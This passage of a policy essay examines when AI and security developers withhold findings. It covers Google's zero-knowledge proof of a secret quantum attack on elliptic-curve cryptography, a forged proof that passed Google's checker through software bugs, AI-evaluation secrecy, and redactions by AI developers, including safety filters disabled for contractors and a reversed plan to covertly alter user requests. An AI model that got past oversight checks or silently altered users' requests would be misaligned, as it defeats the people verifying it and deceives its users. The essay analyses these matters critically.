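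Google's team had published its earlier attacks in full. This time it withheld the circuits, meaning the exact sequences of operations that the quantum computer would perform. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, reasoned that people might delay replacing their cryptography if they overestimated the cost of an attack, so the cost should be public even if the method was not. They also worried that an unsupported claim could itself damage confidence in cryptocurrencies. The proof works as follows:

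1. Google published a hash of each secret circuit, so that it couldn't swap the circuit for another one later.
2. A program used the circuit's own contents to generate 9,024 random test problems. Google couldn't choose easy ones, because any change to the circuit also changed the problems.
3. The program ran the circuit on every problem, checked the answers and counted the resources it used.
4. Special software turned a record of this run into a short mathematical proof that the program had run correctly and the circuit had passed.
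5. Anyone could check the proof with published software, without seeing the circuit.

If a circuit gave wrong answers to more than 1% of all possible problems, its chance of passing every test would be at most:

*0.99^9,024 ≈ 1 in 2^130*

The chance has to be this small because someone cheating could keep making trivial changes to a bad circuit until it happened to get a set of problems it could pass.

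The proof covers only the most resource-intensive step of the attack, which the computer would repeat 28 times. In one of Google's two versions, each repetition needs at most about 2.9 million demanding operations, including some for looking up stored values. The total is about 81 million, within Google's published limit of 90 million. The estimates of how many physical qubits an attack would need and how long it would take also depend on assumptions about future machines, which the proof can't confirm.

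Ivezic (2026), in *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, a discussion on a cryptography forum, suggested that Google's proof was arguably stronger than peer review for this kind of claim. Two weeks later, the security firm Trail of Bits published a forged proof that Google's original software accepted. The firm had found bugs in the checking program, not a better attack (*We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis*, 2026). Its supposed circuit used none of the most resource-intensive operations, which would have made any expert suspicious. Google fixed the bugs, and its scientific claims still stood, but people who rely on such a proof have to trust the software instead of the scientists.

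The circuits stayed secret for two months. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026), written by the researcher who found the improvement, describes how André Schrottenloher, a researcher in France, matched the circuits and slightly improved one of the figures. Schrottenloher worked out the key ideas from papers that Google's team had already published. Google plans to finish its own move to post-quantum cryptography in 2029, so secrecy covered only a small part of the time that defenders need.

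Gidney now thinks researchers should publish openly. He argues that announcing a secret solution draws people to the problem (an attention hazard) and confirms that an answer exists (an idea hazard). Criminals also learn whom to threaten for the answer. We can't tell from one case how long such secrets usually last, and the earlier papers left this one unusually exposed. Still, it suggests that withholding mathematics may not work well when other specialists can work it out for themselves.

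Zero-knowledge proofs would be harder to use for most AI evaluations. In principle, a developer could prove that a particular model got a particular score on a secret set of questions. But proving every step of a calculation is slow and expensive, and large models need an enormous number of steps. The proof also couldn't show that the questions were good, that the testers had tried hard to draw out the model's abilities, or that the score was relevant to real attackers. People have to judge those things, so outside reviewers are more useful here.

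### Is severity sometimes a pretext?

Some critics suspect that developers cite danger to protect their business or to impress customers. Anthropic's grounds for redaction include commercial sensitivity as well as misuse, so the first suspicion is reasonable. As with the Forum's private tier, readers can't tell which ground applies unless the company gives the reason for each redaction. Anthropic's February 2026 report lists one appendix only as "[Appendix redacted]".

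Safety and commercial interests can also support the same restriction. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it limited the model's use for developing rival frontier models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, called this legitimate but said the motive might be a mix of safety and competition. Anthropic had at first planned to alter some of these requests without telling the user, but it changed the plan within 48 hours after a strong public reaction.

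The evidence of hype is more indirect. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, lists the model's perfect score on ExploitBench among its achievements, next to its results in mathematics. A score that serves as a warning in a safety report also helps advertise the model on a launch page. This doesn't make the score false, but it gives a company a reason to publish impressive scores and leave out results that would put them in proportion.

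Developers can reply that an attacker could use some of what they withhold, and that they publish plenty that makes them look bad. In its August report, Anthropic disclosed that its biological filters had been off for contractors for 11 months, affecting about 133 million exchanges, and that many of the vendors supplying those contractors did not screen them well enough. It also raised its estimate of the risk from its models' misbehaviour. A company that used secrecy mainly to protect its reputation would probably not have disclosed the filter failure. Thezvi, who had been sceptical of these reports, said that Anthropic had revealed a lot that it didn't have to, assuming it was not "silently omitting the worst of it".

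In June, Anthropic (2026) also proposed that frontier developers, including itself, be required to test for catastrophic risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency with the power to act. Google can point out that it supported its warning with a proof instead of asking people to trust it.

These are good replies to the claim that severity is always an excuse, but they don't show that any particular redaction was necessary. In at least two cases, the developer seems to have withheld more than safety required. Anthropic accepted the criticism that it could have described the redacted incident in general terms, and the ban on discussing jailbreaks after a fix covers information an attacker couldn't use. Developers could adopt the American classification rule against using secrecy to prevent embarrassment. They could also label each redaction "misuse" or "commercial" and let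 a reviewer with the full text report how many labels were right.
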